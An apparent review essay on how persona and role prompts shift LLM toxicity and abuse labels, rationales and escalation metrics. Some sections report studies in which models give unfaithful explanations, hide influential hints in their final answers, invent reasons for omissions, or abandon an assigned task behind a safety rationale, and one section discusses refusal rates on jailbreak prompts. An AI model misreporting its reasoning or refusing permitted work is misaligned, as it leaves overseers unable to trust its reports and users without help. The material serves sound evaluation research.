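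Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, asked five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain attributes would rate a text. They averaged each result over three versions of the prompt to control for wording. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed better with human ratings when the prompt gave one to three well-chosen attributes, and giving all eight was never best. On offensiveness, only race helped, and only in two models. The toxicity gains are probably overstated, because eight attributes allow 255 combinations and the best of 255 results will often beat a single baseline by luck. A fair test would choose the combination on one set of texts and measure the gain on another.

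No published study seems to have tested how personas change the labels given by the leading commercial models of 2026. Researchers have used newer models to study other questions about personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) examines whether models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, keep up a persona over a simulated conversation. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on open-ended questions and again found small overall differences alongside substantial changes in behaviour. The roles made answers more structured and more expert in tone, but less readable and less direct.

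The exact flip rates are the results least likely to carry over to a current system. The 63% rate comes from testing one small model on one pair of sentences with a one-word answer. Over-flagging may also vary with a model's safety training and with how well the prompt defines the labels. Accuracy counts errors without showing where they fall, so it can hide a shift in errors in any model. The partisan pattern appeared in the larger models, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will avoid it.

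## Reading changes in justifications

A role can change either the label a model gives or the reasons it states without changing the other. An auditor who collects both therefore has to compare them together for each message.

### Four combinations of label and reasons

Suppose the classifier adds a one-sentence justification to its answer. The table shows four invented pairs of outputs for the phone message: "He checks my phone every night. He says it's because he worries about me."

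| What changes | Baseline | Counsellor role |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes. He checks the writer's phone every night. | Yes. The partner goes through the writer's phone each night. |
| Only the reasons | Yes. He checks the writer's phone every night. | Yes. The writer sounds frightened and cut off from friends. |
| Only the label | Yes. He checks the phone nightly and says he is worried. | No. He checks the phone nightly and says he is worried. |
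| Both | Yes. Nightly checks are a form of control. | No. He is worried, and the writer does not object. |

If the label and the reasons both stay the same, the role has had no visible effect on how the model judged this message, though the model's score may still have changed.

A count of flipped labels won't show cases where only the reasons change. The change matters in this example because the model added details about fear and friends that the writer never mentions, and someone who used the justification to decide what help to offer would be misled. The auditor should check the new reasons against the message, then look for messages where adding details in this way would produce a wrong label. If the new reasons are as well supported as the old ones, the role may have changed only the style.

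In fictional role-play, a persona can change what a model says more than what it does. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories and compared their choices with those they made without the persona. At about three-quarters of the decision points, the model's default action already fitted the persona. One persona placed the character's supremacy above any moral restraint, but when the persona called for force, the model playing her switched to a more cautious choice, as it did without the persona.

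If a role instruction changes the label but not the justification, the stated reasons can't explain the difference. The role may have changed the model's threshold for answering "yes", unless repeated runs show that the label varies even when the role stays the same.

An auditor is most likely to read too much into a case where the label and the justification both change. The model may have moved to "no" for some other reason and then written a justification to fit, even if it looks as though the counsellor role changed how the model read the message and the new reading changed the label. If the output format puts the label first, the justification can't have produced the label because it is written afterwards. When the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning could have affected the label, but the auditor still needs evidence that it did.

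### Comparing the words a model marks

Free-text reasons are hard to compare, so some researchers compare rationales instead. A measure called token-F1 shows how far the words a model marks overlap with those that people marked. (For this purpose a token is simply a word.)

Suppose people mark five words in the phone message: "checks my phone every night". At baseline the model marks "checks", "phone" and "night". All three match, so its precision is 3/3, but it found only three of the five words, so its recall is 3/5. F1 combines the two:

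F1 = 2 × shared words / (words the model marked + words people marked) = 2 × 3 / (3 + 5) = 0.75

With a counsellor role, the model marks "checks", "phone", "worries", "about" and "me". Only two of these words match the annotators' five, so F1 falls to 2 × 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. The lower score doesn't prove that the new words are a worse choice, since a counsellor might argue that "worries about me" is the excuse that reveals the control.

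Yang and colleagues used token-F1 to score models' rationales for HateXplain posts, with each of 21 demographic personas and without a persona. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same either way, while Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B mostly scored lower with personas. A few racial and religious personas did slightly better than the rest, and the loneliness personas did worst. Several personas significantly worsened a model's rationales. None significantly improved them, including the personas that had brought Mistral-Medium's labels closer to the human ones, so closer agreement on labels is not evidence of better rationales.

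These scores cover only the 199 posts that annotators had labelled offensive or hate speech, because they marked no words in the 301 normal posts. The study therefore does not measure the reasons the models gave when they wrongly flagged normal posts.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far personas within the same group agreed on which words to mark. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 to 0.76 for GPT-OSS, 0.75 to 0.83 for Mistral and 0.65 to 0.68 for Qwen3. For Mistral's political personas, alpha was 0.75 for the marked words but only 0.57 for the labels, which suggests that these personas often marked the same words but disagreed about how serious those words were. That would fit a change in threshold better than a change in reading. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers calculated alpha on a three-step scale for labels and on a yes-or-no choice for each word.

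They also tested whether a persona brings a model closer to the people it describes. They used questions about common sense and the sentiment of film reviews, on which annotators from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, had marked words. Giving the model a matching persona did not bring its marked words closer to the group's. With or without personas, the models agreed most with older white annotators. A developer who writes "You are a survivor of domestic abuse" therefore can't assume that the model will pick out what survivors would.

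### Reasoning in a persona's voice

Personas changed the style of the models' reasoning much more than their choice of which words to mark. Yang and colleagues scored the reasoning on the Flesch readability scale, where higher numbers mean easier text. Mistral's reasoning scored 87 with the persona that had no formal education and 28 with the highly educated one. Yet Mistral marked mostly the same words across the education personas, with an agreement alpha of 0.78.

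These styles appear in GPT-OSS's justifications for the post about white South Africans looking corporate in their swimming costumes, which it labelled differently under different personas. Given a persona with no formal education, the model wrote in dialect ("I ain't never been to school much") and called the post "poking fun". Given a highly educated one, it wrote about power dynamics and a stereotype that demeans a racial group. With a left-wing persona it discussed class privilege and microaggressions, and with a right-wing persona it described the post as mild mockery at most.

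In both education examples, GPT-OSS discussed the post in its ordinary voice and settled on a likely label before it began to speak in character. The speech in character therefore looks more like a performance of the decision than the way the model reached it. The persona may still have influenced the earlier discussion, since it was in the prompt throughout.

The right-wing example has a different problem. The model had labelled the post normal, but the output format required a list of words, so it listed "white". An auditor who saw only the final output would see "white" marked as grounds for the label, even though a "normal" label needs no such words. A format that allows an empty list would avoid this.

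### Comparing written explanations

In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues (2025) collected short written explanations instead of marked words. They had five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, label 627 texts as offensive or not, with and without personas that specified gender, race and political leaning. The models gave the label first, then continued the sentence with "because" and a reason.

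The personas changed few labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best performer, 97.5% of the labels given with a full profile matched the baseline. To compare its explanations, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its content and grouped similar lists into clusters. The explanations clustered by label, not by whether the model had a persona. Even within each label, those written with personas did not form a distinct group.

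This is good evidence that the personas had little effect on the typical explanation, but an average over thousands of explanations can hide the few that matter most. One text blamed immigrants for the state of America, and every annotator had called it offensive. At baseline, Llama called it offensive because it conveyed a xenophobic message. With a persona that specified race and politics, it called the text "not offensive" because it was a political statement critical of a country and its immigration policies. With this type of persona, the model missed eight texts that all the annotators found offensive, five of which it had labelled correctly at baseline.

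In the published counts, adding race and politics flipped about 120 of roughly 3,070 labels, about four in five of them from "offensive" to "not offensive". The personas seem to have made the model slightly more lenient. Because the model wrote its explanation after the label, "it is a political statement" may only be a justification that goes with a lenient label, not the reason the model chose it.

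Sorting reasons into types is slower than clustering but makes such changes easier to interpret. *LEX-EC* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge from students' introductions whether they were extraverted. An annotator coded each explanation as based on language, on demographics or topic, on both, or on something else, and the researchers tested whether the mix of types changed with the prompt. For messages about abuse, the types could be acts the writer reports, feelings they express, and facts that aren't in the message. If a role led the model to cite more facts that aren't in the message, that would be a strong argument against using the role. Two coders who don't know which prompt produced which explanation would be better than the single annotator in *LEX-EC*.

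A coding scheme captures only the types its designer thought of. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotlight, a method for finding unexpected differences in wording. The user generates many outputs with each of two prompts. Software then searches for sets of words that occur together much more often in one group than in the other, and a person reads the original texts to see what each pattern means. The researchers compared several search techniques on texts with planted differences and chose Premise, which keeps a pattern only if it helps to describe the two groups more compactly. This filters out most chance differences. Premise found a difference in pronouns with 50 texts per group but not with 10, and it often recovered only part of a longer phrase.

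Hedderich and colleagues used Spotlight to analyse answers to opinion questions. They found the pattern "traditional, roles" in answers given under a conservative persona and "complex, multifaceted" in those given under an "open" persona. They also found a rare failure in which a persona led the model to tell readers what the readers believed.

People find such differences hard to spot unaided. In a study with 50 participants, fewer than 60% noticed that two sets of short texts differed in the gender of a doctor, and only 25% noticed that two sets about farms mentioned different crops. In the farm texts, 54% reported differences that weren't there. Showing participants the word patterns helped, especially with the crops. An auditor who reads twenty justifications from each prompt and forms an impression could make the same mistakes.

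A tester using Spotlight on a counsellor role should compare justifications for "yes" separately from those for "no", because otherwise the strongest patterns will reflect the labels. Running it on two paraphrases of the same role shows which patterns come from the role's wording. A pattern such as "safe, feelings" still shows only that the vocabulary has changed, so someone has to read the justifications to find out whether the reasons have changed too.

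### Plausible and faithful explanations

All these methods compare what models write, so none of them shows whether a justification describes what produced the label. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Token-F1 measures plausibility, as Yang and colleagues note, because it compares the words the model marks with those that people find convincing. A model could mark all the same words as people and still have based its label on something else, such as the role it was given.

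*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons for doubting that models' explanations are faithful. A model writes an explanation by the same process that produces its answers, without access to a record of how it made the decision. It may also write what the user seems to want, or invent something coherent. Finally, asking for an explanation can change the decision. A classifier that has to justify its labels may therefore give different labels from one that doesn't, so an auditor should test the version that the developer will deploy.

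One way to test a model's reports about itself is to change something that should make no difference. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. The models had to submit data to a system that always rejected it with a new error message. At every step they also had to rate how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 to 7. In some runs they had a tool that supposedly cleared "internal buffers" and restored equilibrium, and in others one that supposedly checked the system's status. Neither tool helped with the task.

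After a model used the supposedly calming tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average. In all four models, ratings fell more after this tool than after the status check, although no run ever succeeded. Szeider then told the models to ignore the soothing language and report only on their progress. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

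Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what suited the description of the tool, in which case the reports were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside the models that they then reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. The experiment can't show which is correct, but either way the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

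These were reports about a state, and the result may not hold for explanations of labels. It is most relevant to justifications that contain phrases such as "I am very concerned about this writer". A trauma-informed role creates an expectation of concern, just as the tool's description created an expectation of relief. Before using expressions of concern or confidence to rank messages, a developer should check whether those expressions increase when the role changes but the messages stay the same.

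### Whether models disclose what influenced them

If a role changes a label, a faithful justification should mention the role or the standard it introduced. No study described here tested whether justifications do this for role instructions, but several have tested it for other influences.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the suggested answer. Young had another model check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

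In Young's tests, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 54% of the time, but an earlier answer attributed to them only 36% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 83%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68% to 99%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 (75%) is almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found in 2025, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

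The difference between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more to a moderation team. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt could explain part of the gap more simply, because it required the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for disclosure. Either way, a moderator who sees only the final justification may never learn about an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

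Mentioning an influence is also different from admitting to having followed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave fifteen open-weight models material that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. They looked for cases where the answer followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The share of answers that followed the preference without such a record is

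unrecorded share = share that followed × (1 − share of those with a record)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a record, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

All fifteen models recorded the decision more often when a summary stated the preference than when they had to infer it from raw material such as emails. They also recorded it more often when the material was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. A system prompt that asked the models to name their sources narrowed this second gap in seven models, though in Qwen 3.5 it narrowed mostly because the unrecorded share rose for user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

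Like the implicit material, a role instruction such as "You are a trauma-informed counsellor" implies a standard for judging messages without stating it, so a model may apply the standard without recording that it has done so. This is a guess, because Gema and colleagues did not put the preferences in a role. A written rule would at least give the model explicit text to cite.

Where an instruction appears can also change how a model explains its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that was instructed to leave Lincoln out of an answer and did so. The model attributed the omission to the user when the instruction was in the user's message, but made up an account of its selection criteria when the researchers inserted the same text into its private reasoning.

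A model may be able to detect an influence on its answer even if it doesn't disclose it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers trained two small models to recognise when an inserted word or a user's opinion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still often denied the influence. The models began to disclose it only after further training that rewarded disclosure.

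A model can also give reasoning that looks responsible but answers the wrong question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source text when the task required it. In 65% of its reasoning texts, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a careful safety assessment and might not notice that the model had stopped doing the assigned task. Similarly, a model in a counsellor role could be asked whether the writer's partner is abusive and answer "yes" because it thinks the writer needs support. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the justification with the original instructions and label definitions.

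A model's stated reasons may be least reliable for borderline messages, which are also the ones that roles affect most. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that when a model was more uncertain about its answer, the answer was less faithful to its reasoning. This held across all the models and datasets tested. Whether the answer was correct made no consistent difference.

### Using explanations to predict a model's answers

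*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' explanations contain more useful information than studies of hints suggest. If an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

They gave eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave a company. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

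gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations drew on something specific to the model and weren't just plausible accounts of the case.

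However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. The principle sounded reasonable at first, and only the swap showed that it did not govern the model's choice.

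An auditor could apply Mayne and colleagues' approach to hate speech and abuse, which they did not test. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the phone message and cites the nightly checks as its reason. It should then still answer "yes" when the sentence about worrying is removed, and probably "no" when the partner only borrows the phone to look up recipes. Running these variants with and without the counsellor role would show whether the role makes the model's reasons a better or worse guide to its labels. The test works even if the model never mentions the role.

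### Trust in a caring explanation

A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong label as easily as for a right one. A care-oriented role may add warmth and professional vocabulary, which people associate with careful listening. Readers may then trust the label more without having better evidence for it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident in a model's decisions, and *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) notes that models' explanations can influence even experts in fields such as healthcare. Neither paper compared a caring explanation with a plain one, so it is still only a reasonable suspicion that warmth increases readers' trust.

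*Explain the Flag* (2026) provides more direct evidence about fluency. Annotators rated explanations of why texts in English, French and Greek were hate speech. They gave explanations lower marks for content when the system had misclassified the text, but the writing could still be acceptably fluent. They also noted that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

The lower marks for content also support the opposite argument, that explanations help reviewers find errors, because the annotators noticed when the reasons were bad. Draetta and colleagues found their explanations useful for the same purpose. When one writer complained about nasty cockroaches in a basement, Llama called the sentence offensive because it contained "derogatory language towards a group of insects". The label alone would have shown that the model was wrong, but the explanation also suggests why. The model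 seems to have reacted to insulting words without considering their target. A developer can test that suspicion on other texts, which may be worthwhile even though nobody knows whether the explanation is faithful.

I think this argument justifies collecting explanations but not relying on them to support a label. The annotators' job in *Explain the Flag* was to judge explanations, while a moderator with a long queue may read a convincing one and move on. Absurd reasons are easy to catch, but an experienced counsellor might well write "the writer sounds frightened and cut off from friends", and a reviewer has to reread the phone message to see that the writer mentioned neither fear nor isolation.

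## Checking whether a role improves the judgement

A developer can spot a bad justification for a single label by rereading the message. To find out whether a role improves a classifier, though, the developer has to compare its labels with human labels across many messages, and must first decide what those human labels represent.

### One policy or many views

Under a policy standard, an organisation defines what counts as abuse and expects every annotator to apply that definition in the same way. If two annotators disagree, one has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and a senior reviewer settles the label. Under a perspective standard, researchers record how different people see a text, so disagreement is part of the result and does not need to be settled.

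*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of handling such a record. Weak perspectivism collects many views but then combines them into one label, while strong perspectivism keeps each person's label through training and testing.

A role can fail one standard and meet the other. Suppose a policy counts nightly phone checks as control, so the right label for the phone message is "yes". Suppose also that 70 out of 100 teenagers think the checks are normal. A model told "You are seventeen years old" answers "no". This label is wrong under the policy, but it correctly predicts what most teenagers think. A counsellor role that answers "yes" follows the policy and would be a poor guide to teenagers' views. (Even the "no" is only a rough match for the group, because 30 of the teenagers disagree with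 it.)

Care-oriented roles make it easy to confuse the standards. A developer may add "trauma-informed" hoping that the model will judge messages as survivors do, and then use the labels to enforce a policy. If survivors notice something the policy doesn't cover, the better solution is to change the policy so that human reviewers notice it too.

Reference labels can also mix the standards. In HateXplain, the label is the majority vote of three annotators, which is neither an organisation's considered decision nor a full record of opinion. When adding a role makes a model disagree with such a label, the model may be wrong, or it may agree with the outvoted annotator. Publishing all three votes lets a tester count how often each happens.

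Sarumi and colleagues list inattention, ambiguous texts and misunderstood tasks among the reasons annotators disagree, besides real differences of view. One way to check for carelessness is to give annotators some of the same texts again a few weeks later, since careless answers should change more often than firm opinions.

### Precision, recall and rare cases

Escalation decisions should normally be checked against the policy standard. Suppose trained reviewers apply the policy to the 400 messages in the earlier example and find that 110 need escalation.

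| | Neutral role | Trauma-informed role |
|---|---|---|
| Needs escalation, escalated | 80 | 92 |
| Needs escalation, missed | 30 | 18 |
| False alarms | 20 | 36 |
| Correctly left alone | 270 | 254 |

Recall, the share of messages needing escalation that the model finds, rises from 73% (80/110) to 84% (92/110). Precision, the share of escalated messages that needed it, falls from 80% (80/100) to 72% (92/128).

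Which role scores better depends on the summary metric. Accuracy falls from 87.5% to 86.5%, but F1, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.76 to 0.77. Neither metric accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so neither is enough to decide which role is better.

The totals also don't show individual losses. The trauma-informed role added 38 escalations and dropped 10. If 4 of the dropped messages needed escalation, then 16 of the added ones did, since the net gain was 12. The four people whose messages the model had escalated under the neutral role would now get no response. A developer should read the dropped messages before adopting the role.

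Real traffic usually contains far fewer serious messages than a test set. Let π be the share of messages that need escalation, R the recall, and F the share of harmless messages that the model escalates by mistake. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the test, F is 20/290 (6.9%) for the neutral role and 36/290 (12.4%) for the trauma-informed one. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 messages, of which 1% need escalation.

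| | Neutral role | Trauma-informed role | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 727 | 836 | +109 |
| Missed | 273 | 164 | −109 |
| False alarms | 6,828 | 12,290 | +5,462 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 6.4% | −3.2 points |

Recall is the same as in the test because it depends only on the messages that need escalation. Precision falls sharply because there are now 99 harmless messages for every serious one.

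The role adds about 50 false alarms for each additional person found. If only misses and false alarms matter, the role is worthwhile when a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true if the missed message is from someone in danger and a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes, which adds up to about 1.7 extra hours of review for each additional person found. A miss would probably not be 50 times as bad as a false alarm that sent the police to someone's home.

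The team also needs enough time to read everything. Suppose it can read 8,000 messages. Under the neutral role, it reads all 7,555 escalations and finds 727 people. The trauma-informed role produces 13,126 escalations, so if the team reads 8,000 of them at random, it finds only about 510 people. The more sensitive classifier would then leave more people without help, unless the team could put the most serious messages first.

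These projections assume that harmless messages in real traffic are as hard to judge as those in the test. A test set with many borderline messages will overstate the number of false alarms. If the role raised F by one percentage point in real traffic instead of 5.5, it would add 990 false alarms, or about nine for each additional person found. A random sample of traffic labelled by humans gives a better estimate, but if 1% of messages need escalation, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them.

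Lowering the neutral prompt's cut-off may also achieve the same recall. A developer with access to the scores can test this by lowering the cut-off until the neutral prompt also escalates 128 of the 400 messages. If it then finds 92 or more of the 110, the role adds nothing that a lower cut-off could not. If it finds only 85, the trauma-informed role is better at telling the messages apart, at least with these wordings.

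### Whether expert roles add expertise

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether an expert role makes a model know more or judge better. In the revised version, no role significantly improved accuracy across the models, and some lowered it. The researchers compared 162 roles (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as "mother" and "friend") with no role. They tested nine open models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions in fields such as law, medicine and psychology.

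Models did slightly better with roles that matched the subject of the question than with other roles. They also did slightly better when told "You are talking to a lawyer" than when told "You are a lawyer". One would expect the opposite if the role supplied a lawyer's knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after seeing the answers greatly improved accuracy, but methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. Picking the role afterwards would improve accuracy even if roles were useless. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly under each role, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 roles will produce a correct answer 88% of the time.

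These were factual questions, and classifying a message about abuse is a different task. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that whether a role helps depends on the type of task. In their account, roles strengthen behaviour that a model learned in its later training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interfere with facts and skills it learned earlier. They use this idea to build PRISM, which trains a model on its own role-prompted answers and learns when to apply that training.

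One of their roles was a safety monitor, which they wrote at three lengths. The shortest was "You are a safety monitor." The middle one had about 75 tokens and the full one about 150. The longer versions told the model to consider implicit intent as well as explicit content, and to avoid refusing harmless requests. The researchers then sent the model prompts designed to get harmful output from it.

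Qwen2.5-7B refused 53.2% of JailbreakBench prompts with no system prompt. The shortest role raised the refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points, and the full role raised it by 17.7, to 70.9%. The full role also contains more instructions, so the extra increase may come from the instructions about what to look for. Comparing the full role with the same text minus "You are a safety monitor" would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instructions.

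The choice of baseline matters here too. Qwen's default prompt, which calls it a helpful assistant, already gave a refusal rate of 55.7%. The next table shows how refusal rates changed with the safety role, compared with each model's default setting, on all three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 → 66.8% | 55.7 → 69.6% | 63.2 → 65.6% |
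| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 → 79.0% | 19.0 → 29.1% | 73.2 → 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5 → 96.0% | 68.4 → 68.4% | 93.6 → 97.8% |

The role's content seems to matter, because the average of all twelve roles in the study left Qwen's refusal rate on JailbreakBench at 53.2%. But a role cannot strengthen a behaviour that a model lacks. Two reasoning models refused almost nothing with or without the safety role, which Hu and colleagues attribute to later training that removed the models' earlier safety behaviour.

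These results measure something close to recall but nothing like precision, because every prompt in these sets was a harmful request. A model that refused everything would score 100%. The full role's instruction to avoid unnecessary refusals is sensible, but testing whether the model followed it would require harmless prompts. Refusing a request is also different from labelling a message, since a safety monitor that refused to read an account of an assault could not classify it.

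Expert roles lowered Qwen's accuracy on exam questions from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and 66.3% in their longest. Llama's average fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, but this may not reflect a loss of knowledge. With a "helpful assistant" role, Llama scored 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet it lost only about six points on miscellaneous subjects. A fault in how the role interacted with the question format would explain this difference better.

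Hu and colleagues list classification among the early skills that roles can damage, and safety among the later behaviours that roles improve. Labelling abuse involves both, so their account does not predict whether a safety role will make an abuse classifier better or worse.

In their review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) state that a persona such as an expert content moderator has been shown to improve detection accuracy, especially for patronising or condescending language. They give no figure, model or baseline for this, and they cite a 2024 paper by Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz, *LLM-based synthetic datasets: Applications and limitations in toxicity detection*. As its title indicates, that paper is about artificial datasets. Success in having a model write examples to train a classifier would not show that telling a model to judge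 as a moderator improves its judgement. Developers would need to test the same classifier with and without the moderator role before relying on the review's claim.

According to the same review, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, tended to miss abuse, while models also trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, tended to label harmless content as abuse. A role that makes a model more likely to flag abuse could therefore make the first kind of model more accurate and the second less accurate.

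### Whether personas match the people they name

Under the perspective standard, a persona should bring the model's labels closer to those of the people it describes. Yang and colleagues could not test this on hate speech, because HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were. For the common-sense questions and film reviews, they compared the models' labels and marked words with those of the six groups of annotators. The personas combined an age, a gender and an ethnicity, as in "a 25-year-old Caucasian male".

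Giving a model a persona that matched a group made little difference to how well its labels agreed with that group's labels. For GPT-OSS and Mistral, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3 did worse with personas, and its score for young Black women on film reviews fell by 9.2%. Personas lowered Mistral's and Qwen3's agreement with older African American annotators in particular, which the researchers suspect is a sign of stereotyping.

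The twelve personas gave nearly the same labels. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged across models from 0.88 to 0.95 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.98 on film reviews. These topics leave less room for disagreement than abuse does, so personas might differ more on sensitive content, but they wouldn't necessarily match real groups any better.

The hate speech data do record which group each post targets, which allows an indirect test. A Black persona reduced GPT-OSS's average error by 0.05 steps on posts about race, but by 0.13 steps on posts with no target, most of which were normal. The gain seems to come mainly from leniency, as with Mistral's best personas.

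Sarumi and colleagues tested personas directly on abuse and hatred, using an older model, Llama2-13B. One dataset contained 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, all labelled by the same three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. The other contained about 4,000 conversations between people and chatbots. Eight experts in gender studies had labelled these for abuse, usually with three experts labelling each conversation. Sarumi's team wrote a persona for each annotator from the published descriptions and had the model label every text as each persona.

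Alpha measures how much the human annotators agreed with each other, and how much the personas agreed with each other with sampling randomness off and at its highest setting.

| Dataset | People | Personas, no randomness | Personas, most randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The personas mostly agreed with each other far more than the people did. The paper claims this for every setting, but its figure for chatbot conversations at the highest randomness (0.60) is slightly below the human figure (0.65). Randomness makes the personas disagree more, but chance disagreements don't reflect different views. A simulated panel could therefore match the human alpha and still disagree about different texts than people do.

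The researchers then matched each person to the persona whose labels were most similar to theirs. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight experts were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and the eighth was closest to another white woman from the UK. None of the other six personas was the closest match for any expert. In the Brexit data, the persona of a male Muslim migrant matched two of the researchers with a Western background. A company that used this persona to represent Muslim migrants would have got views closer to those of the comparison group.

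Two weaknesses in the study make the mismatch less surprising. The researchers did not know the details of each annotator, so they based the personas on general descriptions, which could not be expected to match individuals perfectly. In the Brexit prompt they print, they also ask the model whether a statement expresses "hate towards Brexit", which is a different question from whether it expresses hatred of immigrants or Muslims. Some of the disagreement between personas and people may come from that wording.

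Specific information about a person may work better than a demographic category. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 individual users' scores on psychological scales together with rules about how such users judge messages. This raised weighted F1 by 1.5% to 4.4%. But when a profane message came with traits that suggested a neutral reaction, the system flipped its classification in up to 9% of cases.

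### Combining several roles

If no single role works best for every text, a developer can run several and combine their labels. Combining helps when the roles make different mistakes. Suppose three roles are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 70%. Since personas in one model often agree closely, the real gain will usually be nearer to nothing than the formula suggests.

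Disagreement between roles also doesn't guarantee that combining their labels helps. Suppose that a strict, a moderate and a lenient role rank messages in the same order and differ only in how much evidence they require before flagging one, with the strict role requiring the most. The moderate role then flags every message the strict role flags, and the lenient role flags every message the moderate role flags. The majority vote therefore always matches the moderate role's label, so the developer pays for two unnecessary runs.

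In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tried to learn a better way to combine prompts. They tested eight open models on social media posts labelled by members of eight groups defined by gender and race, such as Asian men and Black women. The models had to predict the label that members of a given group had chosen, so this is a test under the perspective standard.

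For each group, they ran four prompts on the same model:

- a default prompt, which cast the model as a helpful assistant and expert in linguistic analysis
- a persona prompt, which told it to imagine being a member of the group
- a "value profile", a description of the group's values that another model wrote from 14 labelled examples
- an optimised persona prompt, which GPT-4o rewrote repeatedly to improve accuracy on labelled examples

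The persona prompts usually did better than the default prompt, except for Hispanic women. Atil and colleagues found that personas made models call posts offensive less often, and Hispanic women had called 65% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group. A general shift towards leniency would improve results for groups that flag fewer posts but worsen them for Hispanic women. The default prompt already contains an expert role, so the comparison does not test the models without a role.

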